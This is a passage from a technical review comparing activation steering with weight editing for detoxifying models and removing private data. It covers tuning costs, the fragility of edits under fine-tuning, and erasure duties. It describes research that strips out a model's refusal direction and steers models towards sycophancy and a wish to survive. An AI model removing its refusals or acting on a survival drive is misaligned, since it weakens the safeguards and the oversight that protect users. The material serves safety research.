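A real transformer rescales the residual stream just before it computes the scores for the next token. When α is very large, the added vector is so much larger than everything else in the stream that the rescaled result depends only on the vector. The model then gives the same probabilities after every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for standard transformers without the assumptions of the simplified model. When they steered towards impoliteness at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "rude", "stupid" and "insulting".

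Tests on 11 models and 12 concepts supported the main predictions. As α increased, the probabilities of most concept-related tokens rose and then fell. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off. The share of replies showing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, but sometimes punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

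The theory suggests searching in two steps. The engineer first finds α*, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for instance by depending on only a few tokens. The engineer then picks the strength between 0 and α* that produces most of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a chosen limit. This shortens the search, but the engineer still has to find α* again for each vector, layer and model.

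The operation also affects how abruptly the output degenerates. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as a failure if it more than doubled the average reply length, which usually meant repetition. The 58% failure rate mentioned earlier came from adding the average activation for a concept, while adding a difference of means failed in only 30% of settings. Conceptors failed in 13% of settings when the researchers blended the original activation with the conceptor's output, but in 38% when they replaced it. The choice between blending and replacing mattered more than any of the other four design choices they tested, which included where to apply the conceptor and whether to steer one token or all of them.

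### Contrast texts and token positions

The steering vector also depends on the texts used to build it. In the theory above, M(z) compares two sets of texts, so replacing the negative set changes M for every token, which changes the best strength α. A vector that contrasts toxic comments with polite ones therefore needs a different α from one that contrasts toxic comments with random web pages.

Robertson and colleagues show that the choice of texts can also weaken a vector. They gave each model 100 questions under five pairs of opposing instructions, producing 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer. For some concepts, the vectors point in similar directions for all questions. For others, the five pairs produce similar vectors for any one question, but their shared direction changes from one question to the next. If the direction is (1, 0) for insults about work and (0, 1) for insults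 about family, the average points halfway between them and has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each.

How much a concept's direction varies can be measured by dividing the average cosine between vectors from the same question by the average over all pairs of vectors. The ratio is close to 1 for a stable concept and larger for one whose direction varies. Concepts with a high ratio tended to take more trials to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and to score lower even at their best settings (−0.46). These correlations are moderate, so a high ratio suggests that a concept may be difficult to tune but does not reliably predict it.

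An engineer also has to decide which tokens' activations to use when building the steering vector. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared three choices: the average over the whole reply, the last token of the reply, and the last token of the prompt. For each choice, they searched all their layers and strengths and scored the results from 0 to 1. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards hallucination, the best score was 0.98 with the average, 0.97 with the last prompt token and 0.39 with the last reply token, so a complete sweep over layers and strengths did not make up for a poorly built vector.

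For conceptors, by contrast, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between averaging over tokens and using only the last one. They trained on short contrasting sentences instead of full replies, and the last token may summarise a short sentence better than it does a long reply.

### One strength per concept or per prompt

Because the best strength varies with the prompt, an engineer could search separately for each prompt. Fan and colleagues tested how much computation this takes. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, trying 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for probe directions, which required generating 1.4 million replies.

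A language model labeled each reply as too weak (the concept was missing), successful (the concept appeared in a coherent answer), or too strong (the answer no longer made sense). Human annotators largely agreed with these labels on a sample of 600 (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). As the theory predicts, the success rate rose and then fell as strength increased. Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and method.

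The range of useful strengths varied widely between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase took the strength from too weak to too strong, so a coarse grid could miss every useful strength. Formatting habits such as using emojis or capital letters were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7% to 15%.

The usual practice is to pick one strength for each concept. Trying every strength on every prompt can never do worse, since it includes that choice, but it requires a full reply for each attempt. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier called SteerBoost to predict the outcome from the start of a reply. The search works as follows:

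1. Generate the first six tokens of the reply at every strength.
2. Run the same tokens through the model without steering, and compare the two sets of activations at several layers.
3. Use the classifier to rank the strengths by their predicted chance of success.
4. Generate full replies for up to 20 of the most promising strengths, and stop at the first success.

With difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost found a working strength about 98% as often as the exhaustive search while generating only 11% as many tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as a simpler approach that raises the strength until a reply succeeds, which implies that the simpler approach needs only a little over a quarter of the exhaustive total.

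The classifier also worked on 30 concepts it had not seen, though less well. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the three outcomes with a maximum of 1, was about 0.72 on these concepts, compared with about 0.80 on familiar ones. Its most common error was mistaking successful steering for steering that was too weak.

Searching for settings separately for each prompt makes sense for research but less for a live service. The search may have to generate 20 full replies to one user's request, and a judge has to check each one. An operator with a judge reliable enough for this search could use it to block toxic replies directly.

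### Choosing layers before the search

Engineers can save compute by using activations they have already recorded to predict which layers will work well for steering. Robertson and colleagues take the 500 difference vectors for a concept, measured at the last token of the prompt, and compute the average cosine between all pairs at each layer. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have pairwise cosines of 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33. A high average means that the vectors point in similar directions, and steering tended to work best in layers with high averages.

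To test whether agreement could guide the choice of layers, they ran an automatic search on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B with 50 trials per concept, first over all layers and then over only the 15 with the highest agreement. Restricting the layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found from 13.7 to 8.2, a reported reduction of 39.8%. The best score hardly changed on average.

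The guide noticeably hurt steering for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 at worst. Most of these failures occurred when agreement at the last prompt token varied across layers differently from agreement over the whole reply. An engineer can check for this mismatch beforehand and widen the search if necessary. Robertson and colleagues call their full procedure GRACE, but it is unrelated to the codebook editor of the same name.

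The trial counts also understate how much work the search takes in practice. An engineer who stops after eight trials can only guess that the current score is within 5% of the eventual best, because the best score isn't known during the search.

#### Five or 15 runs instead of 110

Hundia and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They steered each model towards sycophancy, hallucination, a preference for short-term rewards, a wish to survive, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). A full sweep covered 22 layers and five steering strengths, or 110 runs for each behaviour and model.

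Their guide to layers is a measure of separation called d′. They project the training activations onto the steering vector and scale the result so that the two group averages lie at −1 and +1. Then

d′ = 2 / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations within the two groups. If both are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. The calculation uses only the activations behind the steering vector, so it needs no extra runs of the model.

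They then steered only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes five runs, or at the top three layers by d′, which takes 15. The table shows the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut recovered, across the combinations of model and behaviour where steering helped.

| Task and source of the vector | 5 runs (%) | 15 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83 | 97 |
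| Open-ended, average over the reply | 89 | 100 |
| Open-ended, last token of the prompt | 80 | 99 |
| Open-ended, last token of the reply | 33 | 90 |

For open-ended replies, the researchers excluded settings that made more than three of 32 replies incoherent, so degenerate text could not win the sweep.

The 15-run shortcut sometimes fell far short of the full sweep, which the medians do not show. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, the shortcut brought Llama to 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the full sweep, and Gemma to 0.76, compared with 0.96. With vectors averaged over the reply, it left Llama's survival score at 0.50 when 0.76 was possible. With the last reply token, it failed on three of the five behaviours for Qwen. Corrigibility, for example, reached 0.60 instead of 0.93. On multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, it lowered Llama's score from 0.86 to 0.82.

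Small test sets make some of the other differences hard to interpret. Each multiple-choice test had 50 questions, so the median gap of 0.02 between the 15-run shortcut and the full sweep amounts to one question. Even the full sweep left out the earliest and latest layers.

The same geometry was much less useful for checking individual replies. For three of the five behaviours, the position of an answer's activation along the vector showed almost perfectly whether steering had worked on multiple-choice questions. It was close to chance for sycophancy and survival, where d′ was low, and unreliable for open-ended replies. An operator therefore can't use it in place of scoring outputs for toxicity.

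### The cost of tuning nine categories

SafeEdit divides harmful requests into nine categories. If each category needed its own steering vector, layer and strength, a full sweep like that of Hundia and colleagues would take 9 × 110 = 990 runs. The three-layer shortcut would take 9 × 15 = 135 runs, and the one-layer shortcut would take 9 × 5 = 45.

With 32 validation prompts per run, the full sweep needs 31,680 replies and the 15-run shortcut needs 4,320. Each reply must be scored for both harm and coherence, and the engineer would have to repeat the process for every new model.

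This estimate could be too high, because one refusal vector might cover several categories, just as Wang and colleagues found that a DINM edit in one category could protect against another. It could also be too low, because nine vectors that work separately may interfere when a model uses them together, and checking the combinations would take further runs.

### Tuning circuit breaking and RMU

Training an activation change into the weights removes the need to set its strength at run time but adds training hyperparameters. Yunis and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuit breaking was much harder to tune than ordinary fine-tuning when they used it to restrict models to a single task. The best target layers differed between models. Performance fluctuated with small changes in the number of training steps, which they found strange because fine-tuning and DPO did not behave this way.

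The loss schedule may be part of the reason, because it depends on the total number of steps, T. At step 64, the weight on retention is α/2 if T is 64 but only α/4 if T is 128. Changing T therefore changes both the length of training and the balance between rerouting and retention throughout it. Yunis and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Circuit breaking became less stable as the number of training examples grew, perhaps because the method has to change the direction of many different activations at once. Larger adapters improved its results only up to a point. Yunis and colleagues advise starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless the available examples of unwanted requests fall into only a few kinds. They tested refusal of irrelevant requests, such as requests for recipes. The difficulty may not be the same for toxic requests, because harmful requests may differ from ordinary text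 more consistently than one harmless task differs from another.

RMU has a scale problem similar to steering's because its target, αu, has a fixed length. With α = 20, the target is twice as long as a typical activation of length 10 but a fifth as long as one of length 100. A value chosen for one layer can therefore be far too weak in another, which may be why Zou and colleagues found α hard to tune.

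Setting α in proportion to the original model's activation on each text, much as Wu and colleagues do for steering, would remove this dependence on length. The engineer would still have to choose the proportion, the layers and the weight of the retain loss.

### Whether parameter edits need less tuning

Parameter edits can need tuning, as representation methods do. The published values of λ for MEMIT and the number of directions for ProFS differ between models, and so did the best layer for fine-tuning in tests by Yang and colleagues. DINM's learning rate and number of steps also affected how often most models gave unsafe or repetitive replies.

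Ordinary weight training also requires hyperparameter sweeps. For fine-tuning, Yunis and colleagues tried seven learning rates and five step counts, or 35 combinations. DPO has another setting, with five values, so it required 175 combinations. They tuned on one task and used the chosen values for the others, so the settings carried over well enough to be useful, though other values might have worked better.

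Some representation edits are exactly equivalent to parameter edits, so the need for tuning cannot be a fundamental difference between the two families. When steering by αv is equivalent to changing a block's bias, the best α is the same for both, and finding it takes the same work.

It is more useful to distinguish methods by whether they adjust the size of their own change. Simple steering applies whatever strength the engineer supplies, without checking the result. MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a new value for each fact, stopping when the model gives the desired answer or the search reaches its step limit. This helps explain how Meng and colleagues could write 10,000 facts into GPT-J with one λ and one set of layers. Choosing a strength by hand for each fact would have required thousands of sweeps.

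Methods with a training objective can learn the strength of an edit from data, whether they edit activations or weights. REACT, which edits activations, learns its strength this way, while Model Surgery, which edits weights, needs the user to set it. Training corrects only what the objective measures, however, so DINM can reach a low loss even as the model becomes unable to answer other questions.

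Both families therefore need tuning, and how much depends more on the method than on the family. Steering with a fixed vector probably needs the most tuning per concept, but each trial takes little compute because it only involves generating text. Changing a setting for circuit breaking means training again. If each trial took the 20 minutes that Zou and colleagues report for Llama-3, a grid of 35 settings would take almost 12 hours for one model. None of these experiments compares the effort of tuning a parameter edit and a steering method to the same standard on the same toxic or private data.

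### What a sweep cannot show about unseen tasks

A sweep finds the setting that did best on the prompts and scorer it used. Picking the highest of 110 scores also favours settings that did well by chance, so the winning score tends to be too high. Hundia and colleagues avoid this problem in their reported results by choosing settings on one set of prompts and scoring them on another. But both sets come from the same source, so the results give little evidence of how the settings would do on a different kind of request.

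Small samples can also miss rare failures. If a setting makes the model produce toxic text in 5% of replies, a sample of 32 replies has about a 19% chance of containing no toxic ones.

The 2026 studies of search effort also leave a gap for detoxification, because their sweeps mainly made models show a concept more strongly, and removing one could require different layers. A vector that adds politeness only has to make polite words likely, whereas one that removes insults has to suppress many different insults without affecting sentences about them. The studies also used behaviours such as sycophancy and styles such as humour, so none of the reported reductions in search effort comes from a test on toxic requests or memorised personal data.

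Settings for removing private data are hard to test, however many runs a sweep includes. A sweep for toxicity can hold back some toxic prompts for testing, but one person's telephone number provides only one item. An engineer can reword the request for that number, or tune the method on other people's numbers and assume that the settings carry over. Wu and colleagues found that settings chosen on some concepts worked for others, but their concepts were mostly common things such as cities and animals, which appear many times in training data. A number that appeared once may leave a much weaker trace in the activations.

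## Tests after further training, many removals and release of weights

A removal method can pass every test at first and still fail later. Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, more people may ask for their data to be removed, and anyone who downloads published weights can run or retrain them as they like.

### Fine-tuning after a knowledge edit

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) measured how later training affects knowledge edits. They wrote 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into a model, fine-tuned it on questions unrelated to those facts, and checked whether it still gave the new answers. They tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and kind of training.

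The table shows results after 10,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions. The adapter training column has two figures because the researchers tried two versions.

| Model and edit | New answers before training (%) | After adapter training (%) | After training all weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6 | 66.5 and 67.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 50.0 and 23.6 | 74.6 |
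| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 62.6 | 20.3 and 20.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3 | 25.8 and 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 48.6 | 48.6 and 48.2 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 84.3 | 46.0 and 45.4 | 24.4 |

Across all the zsRE tests with these two methods, training all the weights reduced the success rate by an average of 38%, compared with about 29% for adapter training. But the 38% average comes largely from Llama 2, whose success rate fell by 74%, while GPT-J's fell by less than 5%. An engineer therefore can't predict from one model which kind of training will damage edits more in another.

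Further training often undid a larger share of the edits when they were made in larger batches. With MEMIT on GPT-J, adapter training reduced the success rate by about 10% for a batch of 100 edits and by about 30% for a batch of 10,000.

AlphaEdit resembles MEMIT but allows weight changes only in directions where the keys for existing knowledge have almost no component. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this protection also makes its edits fragile. Later training can change the weights freely in those directions, because such changes barely affect the answers being trained.

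A failed edit doesn't always mean the old answer has returned. On zsRE, an edit fails when the model stops giving the new answer, whatever it writes instead. On CounterFact, the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one. With 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, one version of adapter training lowered success by 30.1 points on zsRE but only 4.8 on CounterFact. The CounterFact test is closer to what matters for privacy, because a model will probably leak a real email address if that address becomes more likely again than its replacement, mail@domain.com. A model that only stops writing the replacement may not leak anything.

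*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that, in GPT-2 XL, facts written by ROME or MEMIT survived fine-tuning less well than facts from the model's original training. If an engineer replaces a memorised address with a dummy, further training might therefore erase the dummy before the original address. However, these experiments used ordinary facts, not private data.

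Cheng and colleagues also trained only the layers that editing had not changed. This removed more edits than training every layer did, even though the edited weights stayed the same.

### How behaviour can return while the edit stays

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They used the projection identity described earlier to write steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit weakened or removed the direction for refusing harmful requests. This is the opposite of detoxification, but refusals are easy to count. Another edit amplified a direction for brief answers.

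They then trained the edited models further in one of two ordinary ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 262,144 general examples, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewarded replies that a separate model scored highly, and that model gave harmful replies low scores. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Stage | Refusals of harmful requests (%) | Length of brief answers (tokens) |
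|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 107.8 |
| Edited | 6 | 60.7 |
| Edited, then SFT | 61 | 68.6 |
| Edited, then RLHF | 7 | 59.4 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect after SFT and 2% after RLHF. The loss after SFT ranged from 44% for Llama-3-8B to complete reversal for SOLAR-10.7B. The SOLAR figure is a little misleading, because the same training raised refusals by the unedited model from 60% to 79%. After training, the edited model refused 62% of requests, 17 percentage points below the unedited model, so the edit still had some effect.

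To check whether training had undone the edit itself, Glass and colleagues calculated

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

where d is the steering direction and W is an edited matrix at each stage. A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the matrix writes to d as strongly as it did originally. The average was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. Across the 20 runs, ρ had no significant correlation with how much of the behaviour returned.

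Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction, but the change along d had little in common with what the edit had removed. The average cosine between the two was 0.071 in the runs where they could be compared.

A behaviour can return even if the edit isn't reversed. In the earlier projection example, the edit changed a block's output from (3, 4) to (0, 4). If a later layer computes a refusal score as the dot product of this output with (1, 0), the edit lowers the score from 3 to 0. If fine-tuning then changes the later layer's vector to (1, 0.75), the score returns to 3, although the edited matrix hasn't changed and ρ is 0. The new score can distinguish harmful from harmless requests as long as the second coordinate also differs between them.

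Glass and colleagues did not identify how real models recover the behaviour. They measured the matrices that write the attention and feed-forward outputs, but not those that read from the residual stream. They expect that steering along the same direction again would not remove the recovered behaviour, but did not test this.

Finding an edit intact in the weights does not show that it still works, so an engineer has to test the model's output again after every round of training. This also applies to ProFS, which uses the same kind of projection.

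How quickly a detoxifying edit would weaken probably depends on the new training data. The SFT examples included refusals, which directly opposed the refusal edit. They contained little that rewarded long answers, and the brevity edit kept 73% of its effect on average. Carefully filtered text should therefore weaken a detoxifying edit less than unfiltered chat logs would. But Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of opposing examples, so they can't say how many it takes to weaken an edit. They also used different data for SFT and RLHF, so the results don't show that RLHF itself is safer for edits.

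Filtering protects private data less well. Deeb and Roger recovered facts that were absent from their retraining data, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even loosely related data can restore unlearned text.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that adds a term to the unlearning loss, intended to make the result less sensitive to later fine-tuning. The added term used only maths problems, but the benefit reportedly extended to fine-tuning on other tasks. The method withstood fine-tuning better than RMU and NPO.

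### Forgetting many people

The number of removals also matters. PME stopped nearly all of GPT-J's known leaks in one large edit, but ten successive DINM edits steadily improved only one of six models. Activation steering has a different problem because its vector is an average.

In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about photographs of people. They raise three objections to using run-time steering to make these models forget particular people. Steering is temporary, since the knowledge stays in the weights. It has to be applied selectively, because it would also corrupt answers about other people. The third objection concerns the steering vector, which is the average activation for people to forget minus the average for people to keep. As the list of people to forget grows, the first average moves towards the overall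 average and steering weakens.

Suppose each person's activation differs from the overall average by a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The average for 100 people then differs from the overall average by only about 0.1, and the average for 10,000 people by about 0.01. A larger steering strength can restore the averaged vector's length, but with 10,000 people its cosine similarity with any one person's vector remains about 0.01.

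This calculation assumes that requests come from a random mix of people. If most come from one group, the average instead moves towards what that group has in common. Orsingher and colleagues are mainly concerned about the bias this could cause. For example, a model that forgets many wealthy older people may start to associate old age with low wealth.

Their method, FAUN (Fair Activation Unlearning), trains the effect of steering into the weights:

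1. For each person i to forget, compute a separate vector uᵢ, the average activation on questions about that person minus the average on questions about people to keep.
2. Remove group information from uᵢ. To do this, apply PCA to all the training activations and discard the directions most prominent in the average for the people to forget.
3. Take a question about someone to keep, add αuᵢ to its activation at one layer, and train the weights to give the correct answer for the person to keep.
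4. Repeat this with different people, then run the trained model without steering.

Training stops the model from using the part of an activation that identifies person i. Each person has a separate vector, so the method does not average across people.

The researchers tested FAUN on a benchmark with 4,000 invented people, half of them reserved for measuring fairness. In one test, the model had to forget half the data about men with right-wing political views. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The fairness gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model predicts the attribute for the group and for everyone else. SimNPO refines NPO, and LUNAR is an earlier unlearning method based on steering.

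| Model | Correct about people to forget (%) | Correct about people to keep (%) | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.9 | 67.2 | 4.3 |
| Retrained without the data | 17.2 | 67.6 | 30.4 |
| SimNPO | 42.8 | 61.8 | 6.6 |
| LUNAR | 19.8 | 16.7 | 5.9 |
| FAUN | 34.8 | 57.6 | 0.2 |

FAUN moved the original model about 70% of the way to one that had never seen the data, but it lost almost ten points on the people it was meant to remember. LUNAR forgot both groups. FAUN's fairness gap was small because it removed the group information. Without that step, the gap was 23.3, although the model forgot slightly more.

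FAUN's advantage was smaller when the task was to forget adults with low net worth. The model still answered 42.0% of the questions about them correctly after FAUN, compared with 42.3% after SimNPO. The paper's headline comparison of fairness gaps, 6.35 for FAUN and 25.19 for SimNPO, uses figures from two different groups. For the group where FAUN's gap was 6.35, SimNPO's was 4.90 on the same model.

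FAUN did not weaken as the number of removals grew. When the share of low-net-worth adults' data to forget rose from 50% to 90%, its correct answers about them fell from 42.0% to 26.6%. SimNPO still answered 35.8% correctly at 90%. The main comparison did not include plain run-time steering, so the claim that such steering weakens with many identities rests on the argument about averages.

Unlearning also damaged the model's general ability to interpret images. Unlearning the right-wing men lowered its scores on a standard test from 1,462 to 1,249 for perception and from 672 to 486 for reasoning. SimNPO caused similar losses.

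Orsingher and colleagues use "permanent" to describe where FAUN's change is stored, which doesn't prove that the data are gone. They also tested statistically whether the model treats the forgotten data differently from the training data it should keep. A higher score indicates more complete forgetting. The original model scored 52.1, the retrained model 65.1 and FAUN 55.1, so FAUN closed only about a quarter of the gap.

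### Access, running cost and reversal

Customers who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot steer it or edit its weights. For everyone else, the two approaches differ in several practical ways.

| Condition | Run-time steering | Weight edit, including steering written into weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply it | Whoever controls the running model | Whoever holds the weights |
| Added running time | Some on every reply | None if the model keeps the same structure |
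| How to reverse it | Turn off the added code | Restore a saved copy of the weights |
| After further training | Recompute the vector and test again | Test again and repeat the edit if necessary |
| When others run the released weights | The untreated model returns, unless they add the steering | The edit is included |

Steering with CAA added negligible running time, but Si and colleagues found that SEA, which multiplies activations by a matrix, took about 6% longer per token in one version and 12% longer in the other. The slower version also needed about 2.7 GB more memory than the unmodified LLaMA2-7B before generating any text, an increase of roughly a tenth. The study didn't time any weight edits, but a projection like the one in ProFS adds no computation.

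Steering also lets an operator apply different rules to different customers with one copy of the model. A school could have stricter limits on language than a publisher of crime novels. Weight edits would require a separate copy, or at least a separate adapter, for each set of rules.

Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering to an embedded edit whenever the operator can add code to the running model, because the operator can recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning. The operator still needs to test the new vector, since the behaviour may no longer correspond to a single direction.

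### Released weights

Publishing the weights removes this advantage. Anyone who loads them into standard software runs the model without steering and may not know that the steering existed.

Developers can't control an edited model after they release its weights. Users can fine-tune it, with the effects described above, and people who downloaded an earlier version still have the unedited weights. If someone later requests a deletion, the developer can't apply it to those copies unless their owners cooperate.

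### Erasure duties

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that researchers have recovered private information that models had supposedly forgotten. The paper takes the duty of erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation to cover machine learning systems, and Orsingher and colleagues also apply it to trained models. These are researchers' interpretations of the law, not rulings by a court or regulator.

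On that reading, run-time steering does not satisfy a request for erasure, because it deletes nothing. Hu and colleagues make the same point about unlearning through prompts or changes to decoding.

A weight edit could satisfy such a request in principle. But Hu and colleagues want a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the data, and an edit that only makes the model write a dummy address may fall well short of that goal.

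Some people may mainly want a company to stop disclosing their address, and steering could achieve that on a hosted service if it works reliably. But the company would still hold the information, so a breach or a later release of the weights could expose it.

People don't have the same claim to erasure of toxic output as of private data, because an insult in general use isn't one person's data. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, but this is therefore less of a problem for detoxification, and easy reversal can be useful when a filter blocks legitimate text.

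People who request erasure can't easily check the result themselves. Hu and colleagues argue that outside auditors need access to a model's internals, because testing only its output is far from adequate. Auditors already have this access if the model's weights are open, but the developer of a closed model has to grant it.

The experiments in this section used open-weight models under research conditions, so they provide no direct evidence of how either family performs in a commercial service. They resemble commercial practice in one respect, which is that models are trained further after editing. Cheng and colleagues note that cloud providers, including Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, support adapter training for customers' own tasks. An edited model offered this way would probably undergo further training that its original developer never tested.
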